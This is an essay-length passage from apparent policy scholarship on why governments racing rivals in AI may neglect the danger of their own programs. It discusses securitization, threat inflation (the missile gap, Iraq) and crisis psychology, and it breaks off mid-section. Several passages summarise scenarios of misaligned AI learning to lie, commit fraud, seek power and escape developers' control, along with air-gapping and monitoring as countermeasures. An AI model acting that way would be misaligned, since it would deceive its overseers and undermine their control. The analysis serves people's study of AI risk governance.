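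Both reasons could lead a government to neglect self-inflicted risk even if it had never described a rival as a threat to its survival. Early disagreement is especially hard to distinguish from securitization. Experts argue far more about whether AI will escape control than about whether spies will try to steal it, so an agency that published only what its analysts agreed on would cover theft and leave out loss of control, which is also what securitization theory predicts. Separating the two explanations would require comparing governments that face the same scientific disagreement but frame their rivals differently, or examining how a single government treats other disputed dangers that do involve an enemy.

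The idea that risk accumulates over time may fit AI less well than it fits nuclear weapons. Many people expect the danger from misaligned AI to end once engineers solve alignment. If alignment is a long, untidy process, or if a solution can later fail, the risk would persist and build up as it does with nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year, with the worst of the danger falling within that period.

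### *Situational Awareness* and its critic

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. A month later, Deogin called it a clear case of national securitization, with the United States as the referent object and China as the threat. Deogin reads Aschenbrenner's references to defending the "free world" as a macrosecuritization of the Cold War kind, which in practice looks much like the national version.

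Part of Deogin's evidence is a word count of Aschenbrenner's essay, in which "national security" appears 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. "Existential" appears 7 times, 3 of them about an existential race with China and only 1 unambiguously about the risk that AGI poses to humanity. A count of the three chapters that deal most directly with China, misalignment and Aschenbrenner's conclusions gives different results. The table also includes "mankind", which Aschenbrenner often uses instead of "humanity".

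| | "national security" | "humanity" | "mankind" | "existential" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Free World Must Prevail* | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| *Superalignment* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Parting Thoughts* | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Whole essay, according to Deogin | 31 | 6 | not given | 7 |

If Deogin's totals are right, 26 of the 31 uses of "national security" are in other chapters. In these three, "humanity" and "mankind" together appear seven times and "national security" five times. More tellingly, none of these terms appears in *Superalignment*, the chapter on misalignment, so counting them misses the part of the essay where Aschenbrenner discusses the hazard at home most fully.

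Developers now steer their models largely by having people rate the answers. In that chapter, Aschenbrenner expects this method to fail once the raters can't judge what they see, such as a million lines of code in a programming language the system invented. A system that learns by trial and error to make money may learn to lie, commit fraud and seek power, because these tactics can work. He wants developers to keep the most advanced systems on computers cut off from outside networks, monitor them closely and slow down at critical moments. He complains that no laboratory has shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety.

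He still thinks engineers can solve the problem, and writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and authoritarian rule that might last for billions of years. Deogin quotes him as saying that the scenario that most keeps him up at night is China or another adversary stealing a crucial model, and concludes that he does not present the intelligence explosion (the rapid leap to superhuman AI) as the existential threat. But in *Superalignment* he writes that "what really keeps me up at night is the intelligence explosion", so he evidently fears both.

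*The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead over China would help the United States develop AI safely. With a lead of only two months, the United States would have no margin and would almost certainly rush. With two years, it could delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or give much of its computing power to alignment research. Once an American victory was certain, Washington could offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and nonproliferation. The paper argues that an earlier treaty between near equals would be unstable, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. Cold War arms control was easier because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating.

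Deogin accused Aschenbrenner of hardly considering alternatives. When Clare quoted the passage on treaties, Deogin admitted missing it but still found the argument thin. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation.

A better objection in Deogin's essay is that officials must come to believe that national survival depends on supremacy in AI in order to build the lead, and must then stop acting on that belief in order to use the lead for safety. Security agencies can be slow to make that change. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after Germany's effort to build a bomb had failed. Aschenbrenner partly supports this objection when he writes that the United States is not on track to have a sane chain of command for such decisions.

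Deogin concedes that the essay will not convince someone who thinks cooperation is very difficult, alignment is fairly easy, and an American lead offers the best chance of a free future. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment and cooperation are, and naming a different referent object would not settle it.

This example counts against the simple version of the displacement hypothesis. Aschenbrenner uses a strong national framing, yet he compares misalignment with other dangers, though without estimating it. An official assessment that did the same would be at step 3 of the four-step scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), also written in the language of national security, gives loss of control its own section alongside strategic competition and terrorism. But neither text is a government document, and Aschenbrenner had spent a year working on alignment. An official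 without that experience might be more likely to leave the hazard out. Aschenbrenner's essay also shows that a national framing can acknowledge the danger of a country's own program and treat it as another reason to stay ahead. In *Parting Thoughts* he says that American leadership is the only realistic path to safe AGI.

### The danger of speaking for humanity

If a national framing has these faults, one alternative is to protect humanity instead. Sears (2020) recommended this in an earlier article, *Existential security*, which proposed a security policy with humankind as its referent object and a time frame of many generations. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a response with the same main title, credit him with bringing an explicit theory of security to the study of existential risk, but argue that his proposal could serve the powerful.

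They point out that people have disagreed throughout history about who belongs to humanity or civilization, and that some have used these words to exclude and dominate others. Talk of a single endangered humanity also hides that some groups produce far more of the risk, or suffer far more from it, than others. Whoever decides what humanity needs and how to protect it gains something like a sovereign's power. They fear the likely result is a global security elite that works within the existing hierarchy of states and pursues "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

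Hobson and Corry's other main objection is that Sears substitutes risks for threats in security language. Emergency powers directed at every condition that might someday cause harm could spread without limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis," which they say leads toward global surveillance and policing people before they commit any crime.

Sears died in March 2023, before his critics published, but his article contains material for a reply. He proposed that states and global institutions protect humanity through mutual restraint and resilience. Mutual restraint limits what each great power may do, which is hard to reconcile with rule by one of them. National securitization also concentrates power, usually in agencies that work in secret, so the critics need to show that the humanity framing would be worse.

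The reply holds only if the strongest states accept the restraint too. Non-proliferation, which Sears counts as a partial success, is a poor precedent because the treaty requires most countries to forgo a weapon that five of its members may keep. Aschenbrenner admires the nonproliferation regime and notes that American military power ultimately stood behind it. He wants the United States to use its lead in AI "to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". That is close to what Hobson and Corry fear. It would also do little about self-inflicted risk, because an agency that inspected Chinese and Russian laboratories in humanity's name but trusted American ones without inspection would leave the American program as unexamined as before.

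## Threat inflation: how estimates of a rival grow

Threat inflation, or exaggerating the danger a rival poses, is a separate error from securitization. It matters for self-inflicted risk because safety work takes time, and delay seems more dangerous when the rival looks stronger.

Thrall and Cramer, in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. The word "attempt" suggests intent, but some explanations in their volume involve leaders who believe the exaggeration.

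### Detecting inflation without hindsight

Anyone can compare an estimate with the truth once the truth comes out. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs that an observer could notice earlier, and he treats any one of them as enough:

- Officials make claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible.
- They assume the worst on many factual questions that have little to do with each other.
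- They accept weak evidence for the worst case and demand strong evidence against it.
- They argue in a circle. The Bush administration, for example, cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that Iraq had banned weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Kaufmann finds all four in the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. Scholars of the realist school, who explain world politics mainly by states' search for security, are less sure that anyone can detect threat inflation in time. They argue that leaders can't know what a foreign government intends, so they have to consider the worst case and look foolish only in hindsight. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) offers competing explanations of the Iraq debate, and Thrall and Cramer cite Krebs for the point that people can seldom tell at the time which estimates are implausible.

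That objection weakens the first sign most and the second less. If five unrelated questions each had an even chance of a reassuring answer, all five would have alarming answers only about 3% of the time, so officials who report the worst on every one are probably selecting their answers.

### Why estimates grow

Before 2002, most American experts thought the United States could contain Iraq. According to Kaufmann, the Bush administration got around this consensus by raising a question on which few people had settled views. Instead of asking whether Iraq might attack its neighbors, officials asked whether Saddam might attack Americans, directly or through terrorists.

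Control over secret information helped the Bush administration inflate the threat from Iraq. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were not for nuclear use. The government declassified the dissents in July 2003, after the invasion.

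The president also had more authority than any critic. Congress, the courts, unions and others have some authority on domestic policy, but nobody has standing comparable to the president's on national security. In a December 2002 poll, 52% of Americans said they would trust the administration over international weapons inspectors, and 36% said the reverse.

The press and the opposition did little to correct the exaggeration. Kaufmann cites a count of 393 people quoted in two weeks of network television news about Iraq in early 2003. More than half were US officials, and 4% were skeptical Americans. The Democrats were split, and many feared looking weak. Kaufmann acknowledges that one case can't establish how often such failures happen, but says most of the causes he identifies are permanent features of American government.

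Thrall and Cramer describe a school of thought that attributes threat inflation to the electoral, bureaucratic and financial incentives for promoting threats. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* traces American threat inflation to American power, which lets the country adopt expansive goals abroad that leaders then have to win support for at home.

Even an analyst with nothing to sell faces unequal penalties. Someone who underestimates an enemy may share the blame for a defeat, while someone who overestimates it wastes money, and the public may never find out. Suppose that each missile an analyst misses costs the analyst *u* in blame, and each reported missile that doesn't exist costs *o*. The analyst minimizes expected blame by reporting the number for which

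P(true number ≤ reported number) = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

If *u* is nine times *o*, the analyst does best to report a number that has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the true one. An analyst who thinks the true number is as likely to be above 50 as below it, but sees a 10% chance that it exceeds 200, would therefore do best to report 200. A general who mistakes 200 for the analyst's best guess and adds a safety margin counts the same caution twice.

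### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were building missiles much faster than the United States was, and the supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

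The intelligence agencies recorded their joint view in National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA director's staff drafted them, the heads of the agencies approved them, and anyone who disagreed could add a footnote. The table shows how many ICBMs the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have by mid-1961. Its figures come from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (the February 1960 estimate), and Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of studies and declassified documents.

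| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 possible | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | between the services' figures | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for that month) | – | – |
| Later count | 4 | | |

In February 1960 the analysts switched from counting missiles to counting missiles on launchers, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the later ones. Even so, their main estimate that month was 35 to 50 times too high for a date sixteen months away.

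Competition for money, the usual explanation, accounts for only part of the error. The Air Force wanted funds for its own missiles and bombers, while the Army and Navy competed for the same budget and had reason to make the Soviet force look small. These motives fit the order of the figures. But in February 1960 the Air Force and its two competitors differed by 45 launchers, and even the lowest figure was 136 too high, so agencies with opposite interests had all overestimated the Soviet force.

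Nobody had seen a deployed Soviet ICBM, so the analysts all based their estimates partly on how many the Soviets would need. They calculated how large a force could destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which flew America's nuclear bombers, and then judged how far toward that goal the Soviets would go. The estimates of Soviet strength therefore depended partly on how vulnerable the American bases were.

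In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier Air Force forecast of roughly that many Soviet long-range bombers. CIA economists studied the planes' tail numbers and found that the factory was building the bombers in batches of five, half what the Air Force had assumed. After Sputnik, the Air Force analysts dropped the bomber forecast and, Kaplan writes, essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" while keeping the number.

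### How the error lasted

Evidence against a large Soviet program built up early. A panel of missile experts that advised the CIA had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but the total was 25 when the panel met that August. In April 1960 another group finished checking about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range and rated four others as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a large program would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, whose activity should have been visible.

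The analysts decided that there could be missiles they had no evidence of. They had some grounds for this, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of a vast country. But they also meant to adjust their forecasts gradually, according to the CIA's history. Correcting a wildly wrong number that way leaves it wrong for years. Sherman Kent, who headed the estimating staff, drafted a note in February 1961 admitting that the evidence on deployment was so poor that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. They felt they had to give them because the ICBM was so important.

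Lowering an estimate was also unpleasant. When CIA director Allen Dulles presented the lower forecast to two Senate committees in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson announced that the members would interrogate him about why the yardstick had changed, and the hearing lasted until late afternoon.

Secrecy worked differently in the missile gap than it did over Iraq, where the White House used it to exaggerate the threat. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because he had asked an aide what had become of the missing bombers, but he would not tell his critics about the U-2 spy plane. Senator Stuart Symington, the loudest of them, heard alarming figures from an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas missile. Analysts at RAND, a research organization funded by the Air Force, saw only the Air Force's numbers. They tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles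 and thought this was cautious, unaware that some agencies expected 50.

Satellite photographs ended the argument. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. By the summer of 1961, analysts could see that the suspected sites either had nothing to do with ICBMs or were at an early stage of construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had meanwhile reported that Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. The September 1961 estimate followed. By then the United States was well ahead in ICBMs and had probably been ahead since 1959.

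Not all of this was threat inflation by Kaufmann's tests. In 1959 the CIA's outside experts thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, so the official forecasts were within the range they found plausible. Several of these experts were military officers or worked for defense contractors, however, so they were not clearly disinterested. The Strategic Air Command's intelligence officers did worse by claiming that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Anyone who believed this could treat a photograph showing no missiles as evidence that they were well hidden.

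### From a stronger rival to a costlier delay

Exaggerating a rival does not in itself hide the danger of one's own program. The connection runs through the price of time. Suppose a safety test takes *m* months and lowers the chance of a home-made catastrophe by *a* percentage points, while each month of delay adds *r* points to the chance that the rival dominates. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the test is worth running when

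*a* > *m* × *r*

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a three-month test removes 2 points of risk, and each month of delay adds *r* = 0.4 points. The delay adds 1.2 points in total, so the test is worthwhile. If analysts exaggerate the threat from the rival and estimate *r* at 1, the delay appears to add 3 points, and a sensible official cancels the test even though nobody has disputed the hazard it addresses or the 2 points it would remove.

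Slow measures with modest benefits fail this comparison first. Measures against theft do better because keeping a model from spies protects the lead as well as the public. Threat inflation could therefore produce official plans that cover theft thoroughly but loss of control only briefly, as securitization theory also predicts.

Delay matters most to officials when they think the race is close. If they thought the rival was years ahead, one more month would change little, so a higher estimate of the rival's progress does not always make delay seem worse.

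The calculation also leaves a gap in the hypothesis, because an official who worked through it would have considered the self-inflicted risk, even if they got the answer wrong. Officials would neglect that risk outright only if the rival looked so dangerous that nobody bothered to assess it. Iraq offers a parallel. Kaufmann notes in passing that the administration also played down the risks of its own policy, promising a short and cheap occupation, and that these claims went almost unchallenged before the war. The parallel is only suggestive, because officials who want a war have a reason to understate its risks whatever they think of the enemy.

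An office can neglect its own risks even when its estimate of the rival is correct. Suppose *r* really is 1. It is then right to cancel the test that removes 2 points, but a test of the same length that removed 5 points would still be worth running. An office that has never estimated *a* will cancel both. Similarly, the February 1960 estimate was meant to forecast Soviet forces. If it had forecast 4 instead of 140–200, its readers would still have learned nothing about the chance of an accident with American missiles.

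### The China argument against AI regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of American companies and politicians citing competition with China as a reason to regulate AI less. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race.

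Many examples come from March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state laws could hurt American competitiveness and national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google said policy would decide the outcome of a global competition, and asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Its supporters said the United States would lose to China without it.

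The argument predates the current AI race. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg planned to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Companies have also used the rivalry to ask for more government attention to safety. In its submission, Anthropic urged officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two or three years, and that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. By September 2026 he was urging the industry to slow down.

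Like Convair, AI companies have a financial interest in their claims about a rival, because they would profit from lighter regulation whatever China did. Their claims therefore need checking, and those about China's ambitions mostly hold up. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the high ground in critical AI technologies. The companies' claim that a particular rule would make the United States lose its lead is weaker. In the formula, they may have *r* about right but exaggerate *m*, the months that a safety measure takes. That error would not be threat inflation, but it would have the same effect on the safety measure.

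Abiri thinks regulation usually delays companies only a little and that clear rules can even speed them up. His evidence is limited because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Car makers had decades to adapt to emissions standards, while AI developers measure their leads in months.

Abiri also sees a milder version of the same bargain in China. In 2023 Beijing dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI services but kept its security assessments and political controls on content. He infers the motive from public statements because China's internal debates are closed.

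### How close the race is

Abiri reports that, as of 2025, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had fallen from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. In late 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail them by some months.

Months are the more useful unit for judging a safety measure, because the lead can be compared directly with the time the measure takes. If the lead is six months, a three-month test uses up half of it. But when progress speeds up, the gap in what the systems can do grows even if the lead in months stays the same.

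Advocates of racing argue that because the gap between the United States and China is narrow, the United States can't delay by even a month. Abiri replies that a lead which disappears within months was never worth giving up safety for. Both could be right about how fast China is catching up. They disagree about whether the leader could do something lasting with a short lead, such as using its AI to build much better AI before anyone else can. If it could, even a few weeks might matter. If not, a short lead doesn't justify a permanent loss of oversight.

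### The case that the threat is understated

Public models may be a poor guide to the gap between American and Chinese AI. The leading American labs withhold systems stronger than the ones they release, and Chinese developers could be doing the same. A rival that stole a model would close the gap at once, with no earlier sign in its test scores.

The number of Soviet launchers rose from 4 in mid-1961 to 38 a year later and 91 by mid-1963. The missile gap estimates for 1963 were still far too high, but the analysts were right that a large force was coming, and Penkovsky had warned them of this while also exposing the Soviet bluff. An official who concluded in 1961 that the Soviet program was a fraud would have been wrong within two years. Fear of underestimating Moscow persisted, and in 1976 it led to the Team B exercise, in which outside experts reassessed the CIA's evidence.

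Agencies have underestimated rivals too, sometimes out of pride. Kaplan describes Keith Brewer, a naval intelligence chief who had worked on the American atomic bomb. For years after the Soviets tested their own, Brewer refused to believe they had done it, because he doubted that any other country had the talent. His office later put the Soviet stock of nuclear material at about a fifth of other agencies' estimates. When the Navy then gave low figures for Soviet missiles, they were the closest to the truth, but colleagues discounted them because they remembered the earlier underestimates.

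## How people and groups judge danger in a crisis

The analysts who produced the missile gap estimates had about four years to correct them, and for much of that time they were under no pressure to hurry. Another proposed cause of neglect is the pressure to decide quickly in a crisis, which may lead leaders to focus on the adversary and overlook the harm their own side might do to itself. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, but seldom on officials or with AI as the subject.

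### What makes a situation a crisis

In the 1960s, the political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens a government's most important goals, leaves little time to respond and surprises its leaders. The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 met all three conditions. Officials who call an AI race a matter of survival believe it threatens such goals. But it seldom surprises them or forces a quick response, because governments have watched each other's programs for years and write threat assessments annually. Michael Brecher, who later compared hundreds of international crises, dropped surprise from the definition and required that time be limited but not necessarily short. He also required a high chance of military hostilities, which an AI race does not normally carry.

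A years-long AI race can include crises that last only days. If intelligence officers reported that a rival had copied the leading American model, a president might have a weekend to decide whether to skip the remaining safety tests on its successor. Findings about stress and time pressure apply more to a decision like that than to a report that analysts draft over several months.

### Threat rigidity

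*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that when their vital interests are threatened, people, groups and organizations take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people at the top, and then fall back on the response they have practiced most. That response is probably to study the adversary for an intelligence agency, and may be to build faster for a laboratory that hears a competitor is close.

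Staw and colleagues expect a group to unite when it blames an outside source for a threat and believes it can win. If the group blames its own failings, or expects to lose, they predict that cohesion will fall, dissent will appear and control will loosen. A government that blames a foreign rival and expects to beat it is therefore likely to discourage awkward questions about its own program. Clear evidence that the program was misbehaving should make those questions easier to ask, but it has to reach leaders while they are taking in little information.

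Staw and colleagues based their case entirely on existing research. Most of the studies of individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and the studies as a whole used overlapping but different notions of threat. Later work gives the case some support. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* describes three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a task, and links feeling threatened, as opposed to challenged, with clinging to first opinions and using information in a more biased way. The threat in those studies came from disagreement within the group, which is very different from the threat of a foreign army. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of research and found that scholars had often cited the theory without keeping to its assumptions. The review lists which kinds of threat produce rigidity as a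 question still to be studied.

Staw and colleagues thought that sticking rigidly to a practiced response may be right when conditions change slowly, but does the most damage when they change radically. Security agencies developed their habits by dealing with spies, missiles and armies. Those habits may work well against the theft of a model but poorly against a model that escapes its developers' control.

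### Biases that favor hawks

In *Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 article, Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argue that advisers who favor coercion and distrust concessions get a better hearing than their arguments deserve. They noticed that nearly all the decision biases psychologists had recently uncovered push in the hawkish direction. *Hawkish Biases* (2009), a fuller version published in Thrall and Cramer's book, covers seven of these biases.

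The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining other people's behavior by their character and overlooking their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew the writers had not chosen their positions, they judged that the writers largely believed what they had written. An official with the same habit would attribute a rival's growing AI program to ambition and miss the possibility that it was partly a reaction to the official's own country, which would make some of the danger self-inflicted.

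People also tend to gamble when every option looks like a loss. In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble costs 3,200 on average, yet 92% took it. A 2020 replication with about 4,000 people in 19 countries found the same general pattern, though somewhat weaker. A government that regards second place as a certain loss might accept a dangerous shortcut for the same reason, even if it knows the odds of an accident.

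The evidence for the biases on Kahneman and Renshon's list comes mostly from experiments that involved no conflict. They do cite one wargame, in which players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though the effect was statistically significant only for men. They call the biases hypotheses and concede that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision.

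Overconfidence also fits awkwardly with threat inflation. Kahneman and Renshon expect leaders to think too badly of a rival's intentions and too well of their own side's strength. A leader with both biases would exaggerate the rival's hostility but underrate its engineers, as Keith Brewer did when he refused to believe that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb. Nor does hawkishness amount to neglect of self-inflicted risk, since an adviser can distrust China, favor a race and still worry about what the American system might do.

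### The illusion of control

People tend to exaggerate how far outcomes depend on their own actions, a bias that is more relevant to self-inflicted risk. Kahneman and Renshon describe an experiment in which participants pressed a button to make a color appear on a screen and believed they had substantial control, although a computer determined the result. People are also more willing to bet on dice they throw themselves. Stress increases their preference for strategies that make them feel in control, even when those strategies lead to worse outcomes.

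Entrepreneurs are a larger example. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when it was about one in three. This means they put their chance of failure at 20% or less, when it was about 67%, so they underestimated it by a factor of more than three. Optimism, as well as a sense of control, may explain this.

An error of that size could reverse a decision about racing. In the invented example of a state deciding whether to race, the chance that its own program would cause a catastrophe was 15% with racing and 4% with a slower pace. Racing was the worse choice because its overall risk was 25%, compared with 22% for the slower pace. Officials who underestimated their own program's danger by the same proportion as the founders would enter 4.5% and 1.2% instead. Racing would then seem clearly better, with an overall risk of 14.5% compared with 19.2%. Their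 assessment would reach step 4 of the four-step scale, but they would still recommend the wrong policy.

Nobody knows whether the officials who oversee AI programs make an error anywhere near that large. Francesca Gino and two co-authors reported in 2011 that people overestimate their control when they have little of it but underestimate it when they have a lot. AI developers have a good deal of control over present systems, so they could err in either direction. Culture may also matter. Kahneman and Renshon mention a study in which Japanese participants showed much less unrealistic optimism than Canadians did, so officials in Beijing and Washington may not be equally prone to it.

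### Probability neglect

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for the way strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and barely consider how likely it is. He drew on a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock. The typical student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The odds mattered far less for the shock, with the typical student willing to pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

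The finding has a mixed record. In Many Labs 2, a 2018 project, dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments. They failed to reproduce the result of another study from the same article, in which people chose between cash and a kiss from a film star.

Even if the effect is real, its implications for AI are unclear. Conquest is easy to picture, and an official who pictures it may stop asking how likely it is. But decades of films have made rogue machines easy to picture too, so the same mechanism could make people overreact to loss of control. A firmer prediction is that frightened officials will argue about which outcome is worse and leave out the probabilities, which would keep their assessments below step 4 whichever danger they feared most.

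### Intended harm and accidents

People judge harm as worse when someone meant it. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested this in 2013 by describing damage that people had caused either deliberately or by accident. In one experiment, participants saw the dollar cost of each loss and then estimated the total. Those who believed the harm was deliberate gave higher totals, although the losses were identical.

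A 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues found a similar difference in how people judge harm that has not yet happened. People said they would pay an average of about $14 for flight life insurance covering only terrorism, $10 for insurance covering only mechanical failure and $12 for insurance covering death from any cause. Since the last policy includes the other two, it should have been worth the most.

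This mechanism doesn't require a deadline or a frightened group, so it could affect an annual report as easily as an emergency meeting. If it operates, officials will give more attention to theft by spies and misuse by terrorists than to misalignment, even when the expected harm is equal. Securitization and threat inflation could produce the same pattern, so finding it in official documents would not reveal the cause.

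Some extra attention to enemies is reasonable, because a hostile government looks for gaps in a defense, shifts to another when one closes, and may attack again. A software fault has no strategy, but a misaligned AI pursuing its own aims might also look for gaps. Describing loss of control as a contest with a scheming machine could therefore draw more attention to it than describing it as an engineering failure.

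### Groupthink

Governments make their gravest decisions in small groups, and the American psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that such groups can reach worse judgments than their members would alone. He used the term "groupthink" for the tendency of a close-knit group to value agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives. His best-known example is the Kennedy administration's 1961 decision to back an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, which some advisers privately doubted but did not challenge. In the same way, an adviser who worried about the dangers of their own country's AI program might say nothing, and the group would never discuss them.

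Later research supported Janis's account of the symptoms of groupthink better than his account of its causes. His theory centered on cohesion, the close personal ties among a group's members. Staw and colleagues noticed that all his cases involved an external threat and suggested that the threat might start the process. They also cited an experiment in which greater cohesion did not worsen decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested both ideas by having raters score historians' accounts of ten government decisions. The raters largely agreed with Janis about which groups had suffered from groupthink. Faults in a group's structure and procedures, such as a leader announcing a preference early, predicted groupthink reliably, but neither cohesion nor threat did. Although the study covered only ten cases, its results count against the assumption that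 danger alone narrows a cabinet's thinking.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three group experiments with larger samples. They tested biases that Kahneman and Renshon's work had linked to hawkish choices, including risk seeking when facing losses and the tendency to devalue a rival's offers. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), co-author Carly Wayne says that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction. Giving a decision to a committee is therefore not enough to remove these biases. Experiments on devil's advocacy, in which one member is assigned to argue against the majority, test a more specific remedy.

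### What the Gallup survey shows

The most quoted evidence that a rival changes people's view of dangerous AI is a Gallup poll of 3,128 US adults, conducted between April 25 and May 5, 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% favored US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When asked to suppose that other nations developed them first, 53% were in favor and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. The Axios headline names China, but Gallup's account of the question mentions only other nations.

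Brookings, a Washington think tank, had found a shift of almost the same size in August 2018, when it asked 2,000 internet users about developing AI for warfare.

| | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, no mention of adversaries | 30% | 39% |
| 2018, if adversaries are developing it | 45% | 25% |
| 2025, no mention of other nations | 39% | 48% |
| 2025, if other nations develop it first | 53% | 32% |

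The shift appeared in two polls seven years apart, which makes it hard to dismiss as chance. Its meaning is less clear, because the second question in each pair supposes that the weapons already exist abroad, and a person can sensibly want a weapon in that case but not otherwise. The polls therefore show that support depends on whether the weapons exist abroad, but not that fear of a rival distorts judgement. To test for distortion, a pollster would have to keep the facts the same and change only the language.

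The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Brookings appears to have asked the same people both questions, one after the other, which could prompt them to reconsider their first answer. Randomly assigning each person only one version would avoid this problem. Neither poll included a question about whether the weapons might malfunction, so neither can show whether thinking about an enemy makes people stop considering accidents.

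Other answers from the Gallup survey count against that idea. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed. That question did not ask people to accept losing the lead. An April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* did, and a majority of voters still chose stricter rules. Polling by America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of Chinese leadership weakens support for restrictions, but that still only a minority favored rapid development.

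Worry about AI can also accompany support for military uses of it. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). They had predicted that people who saw AI as risky would be less willing to support military AI, but found that these people were more willing. They suggest that some respondents see the risk as a reason to have the technology. The survey establishes only a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that stronger warnings about AI will produce caution by themselves.

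### Experiments on race framing

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of asking the same people different questions, because participants are assigned texts at random. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment on American attitudes toward an AI arms race with China. Some participants read a short article that urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, and others read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third group read the warning about war along with an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read no article. All participants then rated two policies: spending more on military AI even if this worsened the race, and cooperating with China even if this meant losing some of the American advantage.

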